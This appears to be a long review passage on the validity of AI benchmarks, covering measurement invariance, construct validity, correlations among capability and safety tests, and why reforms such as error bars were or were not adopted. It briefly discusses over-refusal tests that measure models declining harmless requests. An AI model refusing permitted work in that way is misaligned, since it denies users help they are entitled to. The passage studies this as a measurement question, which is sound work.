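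A simpler reply for capability tests is that scores can be compared without a theory of shared traits. If a model repairs 80 of 100 software faults and an engineer repairs 60, the model has repaired more. Invariance matters for the further claim that the model is the better engineer. Sühr and colleagues recall that GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, and that a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. Most people would take a pass from a human candidate as some assurance that the candidate would not invent cases.

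Another objection is that factor analysis, the method behind the loadings, needs many individuals who differ independently of one another. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but developers had derived many of them from a few originals. Running one model 100 times does not produce 100 individuals either, so Contreras weighted the repeated answers to count each model once. Jung and colleagues chose not to run a factor analysis because they did not know what a proper sample of models would be. The same problem weakens the studies that found no invariance as much as it would weaken a study that found it.

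DIF analysis has a deeper problem, because it requires groups of equal ability. Dhar and colleagues call the classical version "ill-defined" for languages, since the language itself changes how well models perform. Their anchors avoid the assumption that models are equally able in both languages. The analysis can then identify items whose difficulty changes more or less than the rest, but not whether the Swahili test as a whole is harder. In IRT, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. If translation made every Swahili problem harder by the same amount, the data would look the same as if every model were worse at Swahili by that amount. The whole shift would be counted as a difference in ability, and the analysis would find no DIF.

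*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers in Chinese and English. It reports which items the models answer differently in the two languages, but does not call these differences differential item functioning (DIF) because the comparison does not adjust for any underlying trait.

### Leaderboards and system cards

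No leading leaderboard or system card appears to test invariance before comparing models with people or one language with another. Dhar and colleagues knew of no systematic use of cross-language invariance tests on benchmarks for language models. Sühr and colleagues list the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 reports among those that tabulate results on human exams, and complain that people regularly interpret such scores without testing invariance. Ye and colleagues' review of the field found that researchers discuss DIF and invariance mainly when a language model is used to assess people, not when it takes the test. These specialists would probably have noticed an exception, but their remarks are weaker evidence than an audit of the reports themselves.

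METR's use of human completion time to measure task difficulty comes closest to an exception, because both METR and outside statisticians have checked how well that time predicts difficulty for AI. For the other comparisons, measurement invariance is still only discussed in papers, which is the lowest level of uptake.

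## 2024 to 2026: Construct validity as a demand on benchmark makers

Someone has to decide what a score should mean for one group of models before anyone can check whether it means the same thing for two. Hanna Wallach, who had applied construct validity to fairness research with Abigail Jacobs, came to think that most benchmark makers skip this step. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) urged them to adopt a scheme that Robert Adcock and David Collier had published in a political science journal in 2001. A longer version from 2025 adds answers to objections.

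### From a word to a number

The scheme divides measurement into four levels. Here is how it might apply to a test of mathematical reasoning:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a term | Proving theorems, solving word problems, spotting patterns, explaining a solution |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to things an observer can record | Solving new word problems by valid steps, however they are worded |
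| Instrument | Questions, instructions, graders and rules for combining results | 1,000 problems in two wordings each, and a grader who checks answers and steps |
| Measurements | The resulting scores | 61% |

Suppose a model gets the right final answer to 820 of the 1,000 problems. In 700 of these cases all its steps are valid, and in 610 of those it also solves the reworded version. The model scores 61% under the definition in the table, but would score 82% if the benchmark maker defined mathematical reasoning as getting the right answer. Both definitions are defensible, but two benchmarks with the same name could then rank models differently, and nobody could tell from the scores alone whether one of the benchmarks was faulty.

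Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. MATH's makers associated mathematical reasoning with problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath's makers had in mind AI's possible contributions to mathematical research. Some benchmarks count right answers, and others also grade the steps or penalise redundant ones. These choices partly define mathematical reasoning, but benchmark makers seldom write out a full definition.

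A written definition of what a benchmark measures lets people debate the definition separately from how well the benchmark fits it. Teachers and mathematicians can debate the definition without reading any code, and engineers can debate the fit. In the example that Wallach and colleagues use most, a test counts text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might object that the definition leaves out the habit of calling them "inspirational". An auditor might find a programming error that drops one kind of demeaning text from the total. The programming error is easy to fix once someone finds it, but debugging would not reveal the gap in the definition.

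A test can fail badly even when the concept it measures is simple. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of tests for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

In the 2025 version, Wallach and colleagues also respond to the objection that current benchmarks "kind of work" and that everybody uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough when people deploy the systems so widely. They answer "Correct" to the complaint that the change would take a lot of work, and add that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes.

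### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Wallach and colleagues illustrated their complaint with a few benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how common the faults were. They searched for benchmarks of language models in the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A language model screened the results, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 papers and answered 21 questions about each.

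The review led to eight recommendations. Bean and colleagues tried them out on GSM8K, the popular test of school arithmetic:

| Recommendation | What the 445 papers did | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | 78.2% gave a definition | Clear, though the problems mix reading with logic |
| Measure only that | 21.1% required a structured answer format, which can be hard in itself | Also requires correct arithmetic |
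| Choose representative items | 12.3% used only data that was easy to get | Varied problems, checked by people |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% took items from earlier benchmarks | All problems newly written |
| Prepare for contamination | No figure | No canary string and no held-back items |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No figure | None |
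| Justify the test's validity | 53.4% gave some evidence | Compared with earlier sets, but not linked to reasoning in general |

The table overstates the quality of the definitions. Reviewers judged nearly half of them contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that specialists widely accept. Sampling matters because convenient questions can differ from the ones people care about. For example, the AIME competition bans calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score there may not predict how it handles numbers that are harder to work with.

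The 53.4% also comes from a generous count, because reviewers included arguments that the tasks resembled real work. Such arguments give a reason to expect validity but don't test it. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, which is the first step in checking convergent validity.

Individual percentages are approximate, because a second reviewer read only 46 of the papers and agreed with the first moderately well (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. Correcting these limitations could not plausibly raise the 16% to a majority.

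Bean and colleagues expected trade-offs and did not require a benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist. They suggested that authors publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item they skipped. They called GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics even though it failed several items, but they doubted that its scores were evidence of logical reasoning.

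### Do tests of the same concept agree?

A paper can define its concept clearly and still introduce a benchmark that measures something else. Detecting this requires many models' scores on many benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias and privacy. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a common label, then checked how similarly each pair ranked the models. This adapts the matrix that Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, with models in place of people.

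They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored hardly better than the mid-ranked ones. On the other four, the ranking seemed to depend on whether a model followed the answer format. The prompt for one of these, bAbI, told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

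Among the remaining 48, capability tests with the same label ranked the models consistently, but safety tests often did not. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe text, the correlations between tests with the same label varied widely and were often around zero or negative. A developer could therefore report a bias test on which its model leads and leave out another on which it trails.

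Capability tests had the opposite problem, because a reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. The rankings therefore give little evidence that reasoning tests and knowledge tests measure different abilities. Summarisation was the only capability with a distinct ranking of the models.

Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison on individual answers, using the Rasch model from item response theory. For each pair of tests, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once with a single ability estimate per model for both tests and once with a separate estimate for each test. They measured how often a right answer received a higher predicted chance of being right than a wrong answer did. If two tests measure different things, separate estimates should predict noticeably better.

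| Pair of tests | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.2 points |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 1.6 points |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 1.1 points |
| Two capability tests with the same label | 1.2 points |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 3.2 points |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 6.2 points |

There is no more reason to assume separate abilities for a reasoning test and a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. There is even less reason to do so for two knowledge tests, which hints that "knowledge" may be a more coherent category than "reasoning".

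Over-refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmless requests. Desai and colleagues consider them a success because they separate so clearly from refusal tests, but this is only partly convincing. Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, so a single trait, caution, could raise one score and lower the other. The Rasch model cannot represent an inverse relation, so it may have split one trait into two abilities. The evidence that over-refusal is distinct from capability is much stronger. The ranking of models on one over-refusal test, OR-Bench, was far closer to the rankings on other over-refusal tests than to those on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

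### The influence of the scoring format

Campbell and Fiske had warned that two questionnaires can correlate because they share a method. Desai and colleagues looked for the same effect in tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They used shared concept and shared scoring format to predict how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed. The formats were multiple choice, a free answer compared with a key, and a free answer graded by a language model. Shared format had a weight of 0.275 in the prediction, and shared concept had a weight of 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the weight of shared format rose to 0.526 and the effect of shared concept disappeared.

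The second result is weaker than it looks, because a language model graded all but one of the refusal tests and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests. No calculation can therefore cleanly separate the effect of the grading method from the effect of testing refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. This suggests that a test's format affects its ranking of the models, but it is only one case.

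Bias tests give clearer evidence of a method effect. A gender score on one benchmark agreed better with the race score on the same benchmark than with gender scores on others. If the benchmarks measured racial bias and gender bias separately, the gender scores should have agreed best with each other.

The group also examined BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report in recent commercial releases. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that, on average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with the other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

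This does not prove that BBQ is a poor test of bias, because the other bias tests agree so little with each other that BBQ could hardly have agreed with all of them. Nobody has validated any of them well enough to serve as the standard. But if a company reports only BBQ accuracy, a better score is weak evidence about bias, since a gain in reasoning could also have produced it.

Desai and colleagues checked that their findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024. However, their labels relied on judgment because benchmark makers often describe their aims vaguely.

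### A general ability, or several parts

Desai and colleagues concede that one dominant ability may drive scores on many tests, and that they did not allow for it. That matters a great deal for the finding about reasoning and knowledge. Suppose every test has a correlation of g with a general ability. If two tests have a correlation of r with each other, the correlation that remains after removing the general ability is

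$$\frac{r-g^2}{1-g^2}.$$

If each test correlates 0.85 with the general factor g, controlling for g reduces a correlation of 0.80 between two reasoning tests to 0.28, and a correlation of 0.75 between a reasoning test and a knowledge test to 0.10. Two similar raw correlations could therefore hide a real difference between the concepts. The group suggests this kind of correction for future work.

People who believe in a general ability can go further and say that the tests agree because some models really are better than others at nearly everything. In an Oxford thesis that appeared online in February 2026, Kearns tried to explain the agreement without a general ability, tracing the dominant factor in leaderboard scores to model size. The data were 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard, and the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks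 shared. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size raises several capabilities, and those capabilities produce the scores with some measurement error.

Three main capabilities emerged. The first, which appeared in the smallest models, involved counting and simple parsing. The second involved judgments such as recognising sarcasm. The third, found mostly in the largest models, involved keeping track of many steps. To test the statistical model, Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted its scores from the other tasks. On most of the 19 tasks, the predictions were better than those of a rival method that does not account for measurement error.

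However, model size explained only about 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, and the link does not rule out a general ability. Older children do better at both vocabulary and arithmetic, and they are still better at both even though the two scores are less closely related after controlling for age. Similarly, if larger models really are more able, controlling for size removes part of that ability too. Kearns also notes that the data come from a single collection of rather artificial tasks, and that the analysis cannot show what causes the scores.

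Weak correlations can also be harmless, because some useful scores combine parts that need not go together. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs. Safety may be similar, since what counts as safe depends on the user, the task and people's values. But just as a baby's pulse alone should not be reported as an Apgar score, a test of one part of bias should not be reported as a measure of the whole. If bias has many parts, the makers of each test should say which part it covers, and developers should report results from more than one test.

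### When a ranking is enough

Another reply is that a benchmark doesn't have to measure an ability if all anyone wants is to know which model is better. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree up to a point, because they think validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score. They distinguish five kinds of conclusion:

| Conclusion from a score | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new items of the same kind | Enough independent items that the model has not influenced |
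| It will do as well on related benchmarks | Similar results on other data and with other measures |
| It will do as well at the task in general | Questions, data and scoring that represent the task |
| No model could do much better | Varied models, plenty of data and the relevant variables |
| People should use it for a given purpose | Useful, fair and without harmful side effects |

ImageNet shows that a flawed benchmark can still support modest conclusions. Its competition counted an answer as right if the correct label was among a model's five guesses. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a photo of a miniature schnauzer would therefore get full credit. About 20% of the images also had more than one plausible label. Freiesleben and Zezulka nevertheless accept ImageNet as a measure of engineering progress because its ranking of models held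 up on other image collections.

Their other case, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, is the reverse. In it, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American teenagers, such as school grades and hardship at home. When researchers resampled the test data for grades, the winner changed more than half the time. The ranking was very unreliable, but the finding that every model predicted badly did not depend on it.

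Claims about reasoning or general intelligence need more than either case does. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and for test items that represent the behaviour the theory predicts. Research on human intelligence suggests that this is hard to do.

The ranking defence therefore works for many capability tests, because tests with the same label mostly rank models in a similar order. It supports the claim that a model ranks first on a set of reasoning tests, but not the claim that it reasons best, since knowledge tests rank models in nearly the same order. The defence is much weaker for safety, where the order often depends on which test is used.

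### What developers highlight

Some developers publish part of the evidence. Bean and colleagues praise a study of models' dangerous abilities by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind for a clear definition that guided the design of the tasks. Phuong and colleagues also repeated trials and found that the best results came from answers the models were unlikely to give, so they could separate tasks a model could not do from tasks it was only unlikely to complete. Benchmark makers can now run some checks themselves. Because Desai and colleagues released all their data, the maker of a new test can see which existing tests it agrees with just by running it on some of the same models.

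Developers show much less interest in such questions when they announce new models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. They counted 231, of which 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular, the 2025 AIME, appeared in fewer than half the releases. Even a reader who trusted every benchmark would often have found no shared one for comparing two models.

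Developers also disagreed about what the same benchmark measures, and the labels they gave it were far from systematized concepts. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Part of the confusion starts with the benchmark makers. Baack and colleagues read the papers behind five of the most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and found that all five distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. Two of the tests, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, were meant to have questions that nobody could answer by searching the web, but a question can be that obscure without requiring reasoning. GPQA's makers also had a narrower purpose than its users,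 because they wanted material for experiments on how people could supervise a model whose answers they can't easily check.

The study is limited because one person assigned the benchmarks to categories, though the other researchers reviewed the choices. It also left out system cards and technical reports, where a developer would be more likely to discuss validity. That omission probably explains why it found no safety benchmarks in the announcements.

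Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that years of criticism have not made developers rely less on benchmarks, partly because there is no better alternative. Humanity's Last Exam is an example. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's appearances in that year's announcements came after the report. Developers kept using the test, though the figure doesn't show that they favoured it more after learning of its errors, since about half the year was still to come.

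## Why some criticisms were taken up and others were not

By December 2026, researchers had acted on the four criticisms to very different degrees. Item response theory (IRT) had spread without any conference asking for it. The table shows the level of uptake and four features that might explain the differences. The entries for those features are rough judgements.

| | Uptake | Cost to an author | Do existing data suffice? | What it puts at risk | Who can enforce it |
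|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bars | Requested by NeurIPS and standards bodies | Almost none over test items, high over training runs | Yes, for test items | Narrow leads | Conferences, leaderboards |
| Construct validity | Discussed in papers | High | In part, from many models' scores | The claim, and for safety tests often the ranking | Reviewers, by judgement |
| Measurement invariance | Discussed in papers | High | Seldom | Comparisons with people or between languages | Leaderboards could, but none appears to |
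| Contamination | Tools exist, and checks bind where evaluators hide the questions | Moderate for developers, high for outsiders | Only developers have the training text | The score and the ranking | Whoever controls the questions |
| IRT | In regular use for short tests and indices | Low, and it saves questions | Yes | Very little | Nobody needs to |

Cost does not explain which criticisms were taken up. Companies still usually leave out error bars over test items, which take one line of code to add. New secret questions are expensive, yet Scale AI paid people to write more than a thousand arithmetic problems. The availability of data does not explain the difference either, since IRT and error bars over items both need only a list of right and wrong answers.

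A dislike of methods from other fields doesn't explain the difference either. Machine learning took up IRT, which came from psychometrics, and speech researchers were recommending McNemar's test, also from psychometrics, in 1989. So the fact that construct validity came from psychology is not enough to explain what held it back.

### One agreed measure

Koch and Peterson offer the broadest explanation, although they were explaining the rise of deep learning, not which criticisms the field accepts. They contrast two ways of judging scientific work. Under organic evaluation, researchers weigh accuracy, simplicity, cost, novelty and other values against each other through peer review and citation, and agreement may take years. Under formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few values to judge by, which gives a clear verdict at once. Most sciences use both, and reserve formal evaluation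 mainly for applied work such as clinical trials. DARPA's contests brought formal evaluation to AI, where it later replaced much of the organic evaluation.

Good evidence supports the historical part of this account. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including DARPA programme managers and industry researchers, and estimated how often each of five approaches to AI was used in 90,000 papers from 14 venues. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while work on the other approaches stayed flat. In the 1990s, researchers had still valued other things besides accuracy. One theory of learning also required an algorithm to work with little data and computing time, and another favoured simple models.

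By 2017 the change had become a public dispute. When accepting a NeurIPS award for a ten-year-old paper, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht recalled the "rigor police" who had once held them to strict standards, and compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied that abandoning a method that works because its theory lags behind is like looking under a street light for car keys you know you dropped elsewhere.

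If accuracy on a shared test is the one agreed value, a criticism should succeed when it makes the score more trustworthy and fail when it disputes that the score is the right goal. Koch and Peterson do not draw this conclusion, so applying their history to the four criticisms is an inference. The explanation fits contamination, where the remedy protects the score, and IRT, which produces the same kind of score from fewer questions. It also fits construct validity, which requires researchers to argue about what a word such as "reasoning" means, the kind of slow debate that benchmarks had replaced.

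If criticisms that refine the measure are readily taken up, error bars should have become routine decades ago. Campolo's account of benchmarks suggests a reason why they did not, though it does not discuss error bars. In that account, benchmarks serve to calm disputes among engineers, and researchers who had resented being ranked by their funders soon began scoring themselves as often as they could. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Campolo quotes, called the cycle of training and testing "addictive", like a gambling game. Error bars can reopen those disputes, because two models whose intervals overlap widely have no clear winner.

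Some prominent machine learning researchers now share the worry about relying on a single measure. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Peter Norvig of Google, accepts that benchmarking was unusually effective. It argues that benchmarking suited the question of whether machines can behave intelligently because tasks that test this have right answers. Whether a system is safe or interpretable depends on criteria that people first have to agree on. That would help explain why safety tests with the same label rank models so differently, while capability tests mostly produce similar rankings.

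Machine learning conferences did not always require a paper to beat existing methods. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a way of producing realistic images, expressly made no claim to do so. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

### Rewards for bold claims

Oh counted how often leads on public leaderboards look fragile, and blames institutions. Bold claims help a paper get past reviewers, who also ask authors to compare their method with the latest record. Readers take even a plain phrase such as "ranks first on this benchmark" to mean that the method is better. No conference punishes authors for claiming more than their results support.

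The result is a trap that no author can escape alone. Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, and a cautiously worded paper has only a 20% chance when all the others are bold. An author who alone switches to cautious wording lowers their chance of acceptance by five percentage points. If every author switched, the conference would still accept a quarter of the papers, so authors as a group would lose nothing. But someone has to make everybody switch at once.

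Oh argues that the barrier must be institutional, because the checks need no new experiments, most researchers know the problem, and practice has not changed. But researchers could also be neglecting the checks because they sincerely doubt the remedy. Drummond thought significance tests had become an empty ritual, and Recht called the NeurIPS question about error bars an obsession. Nobody has tested how much of the neglect comes from incentives and how much from such doubts.

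In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) ask why researchers keep using benchmarks they know to be flawed. They attribute this partly to incentives, since academics who build benchmarks want citations and companies want to show that their newest product is better. Good benchmarks are also hard to make. A careful benchmark takes far more work than a well-advertised one that models will soon master, and in the short term it has no more influence. They propose a separate profession of test builders, similar to the specialists who made instruments for later astronomers and biologists, whereas Galileo had ground his own lenses.

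Examinations already have such a profession, with powers that benchmark builders lack. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) contrasts the effort that goes into making the SAT fair with AI benchmarking's reliance on "courtesy or goodwill". Incentives explain well why a remedy that takes almost no effort goes unused. They don't explain as well why error bars were taken up more than construct validity, because authors could ignore both without penalty.

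### Claims that new data cannot refute

Psychologists did not reform quickly either. They were discussing basic faults in their statistics in the 1960s, but these became a public crisis only in the 2010s, when many published findings failed to replicate. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) draws on hundreds of papers to compare errors in social psychology with those in machine learning.

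| Stage of research | Social psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Small samples and noisy measures | Wrong labels and under-represented groups |
| Preparing data | Choices made after seeing whether a result is significant | Choices made after seeing which model scores best |
| Choosing a model | Simple equations for complicated behaviour | An assumption that future data will resemble past data |
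| Evaluating | A search for a p-value below 0.05 | A search for a record score, often against poorly tuned rivals |
| Reporting | Findings about "people" from an unrepresentative few | Names such as "reading comprehension" for a score on one dataset |

The most useful parallel is between the two searches. In both fields, the threshold for publication influences many small choices, and researchers can reach it without intending to mislead.

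Hullman and colleagues also found that typical claims in both fields are nearly impossible to refute. Suppose a paper reports that a new method scores 91% on a dataset. If the method then scores 80% on fresh data, the paper is still correct, because it never specified the population that the dataset represents. Its contribution is a tool that did well on one problem. For example, no claims in the original papers had to be withdrawn after the ImageNet replication.

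That suggests another explanation for the uneven uptake, although Hullman and colleagues did not apply their argument to it. Reporting a score implies that the model had not seen the answers, so critics who find contamination can show that a particular score is wrong. A critic of construct validity usually shows only that a score does not support a broader conclusion, which the paper may have hinted at without stating.

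In their comparison, machine learning also has an advantage, a "cat and mouse" pattern in which one group finds a weakness and another quickly removes it by redefining the problem or changing the method. After researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, for example, others made classifiers much harder to fool. Criticism works well in this field when it comes with a new target to beat, which error bars do not provide. Contamination gave benchmark makers the task of writing questions that no model had seen, and private and renewed tests followed within a few years.

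Hullman and colleagues warned against treating a borrowed remedy as proof of quality, as when researchers assume that their work must be rigorous because "now we do statistical testing". Machine learning's experience with significance tests in the 2000s supports their warning.

### Criticism that is easy to publish

Critics have had no trouble being heard. NeurIPS and ICML both have tracks for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) classified all 191 papers from 2025 that could be retrieved along with a review. A language model sorted the papers, and a person who had not seen its answers agreed with them on 81% of the papers.

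| Main purpose of the paper | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To change an existing practice, such as a benchmark | 143 | 74.9% |
| To propose a new goal or direction | 33 | 17.3% |
| To describe the state of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| To predict where it is going | 4 | 2.1% |

Yang and colleagues propose several reasons for this pattern. Anyone can run an experiment to check whether benchmark X rewards a trick, but deciding whether the field should pursue Z requires a judgement about its whole future. Machine learning researchers also expect measurements, which a critic of an existing test can supply at once. A critique gives a young researcher a clear-cut publication, whereas a proposal for a new direction may look like speculation to a hiring committee.

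These reasons are plausible, but the study did not test them, and its reviewer ratings count against them. Reform papers are much more common than papers proposing new goals, but reviewers did not rate them higher, giving them an average of 6.24 out of 10 compared with 6.29 for new goals. The sample also leaves out papers withdrawn after rejection, so it cannot show whether the two kinds are rejected at different rates.

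The numbers do show that the lowest level of uptake means little, since a field can fill its conferences with criticism of its benchmarks and go on using them. Yang and colleagues compared the 2025 papers with a few famous ones that had changed what researchers worked on, and found that most of the famous papers gave others something to build on, such as a method, a dataset or a set of experiments. Their list is short and hand-picked, but it fits the fact that IRT, which came as software, was taken up more than construct validity, which came as an argument.

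Criticisms of construct validity were also more likely to be taken up when they could be checked. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after engineers identified specific tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. Broad doubts about whether any benchmark measures general intelligence have not led developers to retire any. Even specific errors are not always enough, since developers kept quoting Humanity's Last Exam after FutureHouse disputed many of its answers.

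### Readers outside the conferences

Koch and Peterson report that leading companies such as OpenAI only occasionally submit their work for publication, so reviewers seldom have the chance to ask them for error bars. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Ken Church, a former research director at Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". When NIST recommended confidence intervals in 2026, it was addressing companies that no longer depended on its contests or its money.

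Customers and investors now read benchmark results too. Baack and colleagues studied model releases from 2025 and concluded that developers use the benchmarks they highlight more to position a product in the market than to measure it. Companies will also pay for high scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

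But the timing does not support the change of audience as the main cause. Conference papers were already leaving out confidence intervals when most of their readers were other researchers. The change better explains why a remedy that conferences request does not reach company announcements.

Buyers may also want good measurement. According to Campolo, much of the demand for standard benchmarks in the 1960s came from firms that needed to justify buying expensive computers. Companies that build on language models have a similar interest. Saxon and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which a Canadian court held liable for a discount that its chatbot had invented. A high score on a test of general knowledge would not have warned the airline. Such customers have good reason to ask whether a test measures what they need, but most lack the tools to build a better one.

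### Who brings the criticism

The critics' standing in machine learning seems to matter less than one might expect. Dietterich, Demšar and Miller all worked in the field, but error bars are still optional. Wallach was at Microsoft Research when she brought construct validity to the field, and Norvig put his name to the complaint about using a single measure. The two criticisms that insiders pressed most persistently were taken up to different degrees.

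Outsiders face a particular obstacle. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that machine learning researchers regard claims about social benefit as outside their job, so nobody has to defend those claims. They use the term "computational capture" for the way computational goals push aside social or practical ones. In one of their examples, reviewers repeatedly rejected papers by computer-network researchers who departed from the usual idea of innovation. The reviewers called the papers irrelevant or trivial, and the researchers compromised on how they presented their work's effect on society. The paper is a philosophical argument with illustrations, so it documents that such rejections happen but not how often.

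Influence over benchmarks is also concentrated. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher who had traced dataset use across about 400 institutions said that about 12 of them had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. A few laboratories could therefore change common practice quickly, but most critics work elsewhere.

Outsiders have succeeded when they held power over something that researchers needed. DARPA could reorganise speech recognition because it awarded the grants. Campolo cites the historian Theodore Porter's finding that American army engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis only when political pressure forced them to justify their projects. Kou and colleagues describe how scientists developed a second, more practical kind of drug trial after AIDS activists in the 1980s objected to trials that enrolled only very similar patients. Psychometricians have no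 comparable power over AI companies.

### Past success as evidence

People have better reasons than habit to defend benchmarks. Hardt accepts the critics' case against benchmarks, including the harm to underpaid workers who label the data, but points out that benchmarks drove the field's progress. The statistician David Donoho, whom Campolo quotes, observed that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that systematically applied the common task framework.

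Image recognition improved for a decade despite missing error bars, and the ranking of models held up on new data. This is evidence that their absence did not often lead researchers to follow the wrong model, since progress should otherwise have stalled. Error bars change few decisions when each new record beats the last by several points.

Donoho's observation is weaker evidence that shared tests cause success, because shared tests are easiest to set up where success is already simple to measure. Recht made this point in a comment on Donoho's work that Lotfi and colleagues quote. He described machine learning as a giant search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the others. The record therefore provides little evidence about the goals that the search passed over.

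Past success also supports only rankings from large tests whose training data everyone knew, because those were the claims that succeeded. It was a good argument for neglecting error bars in 2015, but it is a much weaker argument for neglecting them in a company announcement in 2026.

### A comparison with medical journals

Two explanations together fit all the cases, though neither does alone. Authors adopt a remedy freely when it leaves their claim intact, as item response theory does. When a remedy threatens the claim, they adopt it only where someone, such as the operator of a private test, can reject results that lack it. Error bars threaten only narrow leads, and conferences have asked for them without rejecting papers that lack them. Tests of construct validity and measurement invariance threaten larger claims, and nobody rejects those claims for lack of evidence.

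This explanation should not inspire much confidence, because it came after a look at all five cases. Suppose someone sorts five remedies into successes and failures and then looks for a yes-or-no feature that separates them. A feature with purely random values would do so, in one direction or the other, with a probability of 1/16. If the person considers ten such features, the probability that at least one works is

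$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 0.48.$$

A new case is therefore more useful than another argument about the old ones. Oh proposes medicine, where journals faced a similar problem. The CONSORT statement, first published in 1996, lists what authors should report about a randomised trial, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. Following it requires no new experiments, and a full report can expose a weak trial. Journals can also refuse a paper. *Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by high impact factor medical journals* reports that three international editors' bodies and well over 200 journals had endorsed it within about a decade. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) updated it again in *CONSORT 2025 statement*.

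Reporting did improve, though less than the comparison with medicine might suggest:

| Evidence | What changed |
|---|---|
| A 2006 review of journals that had endorsed CONSORT | Better reporting, but some of the underlying studies were weak |
| Abstracts of psychiatric trials | Average completeness rose from 38.4% to 45.4% |
| Trials of a dietary fibre and heart-disease risk | 15 of 36 items improved significantly |
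| Abstracts of HIV trials | Some items improved, and others stayed the same or got worse |

Turner, Moher and colleagues (2011) summarise the 2006 review in *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting*. The other rows come from *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry*, *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* and *Abstracts reporting of HIV/AIDS randomized controlled trials*. These three compare trials from before and after a guideline appeared, so they cannot separate its effect from a general improvement in standards. The study of machine learning's own checklists had the same problem, because authors had begun to share code before any conference asked about it.

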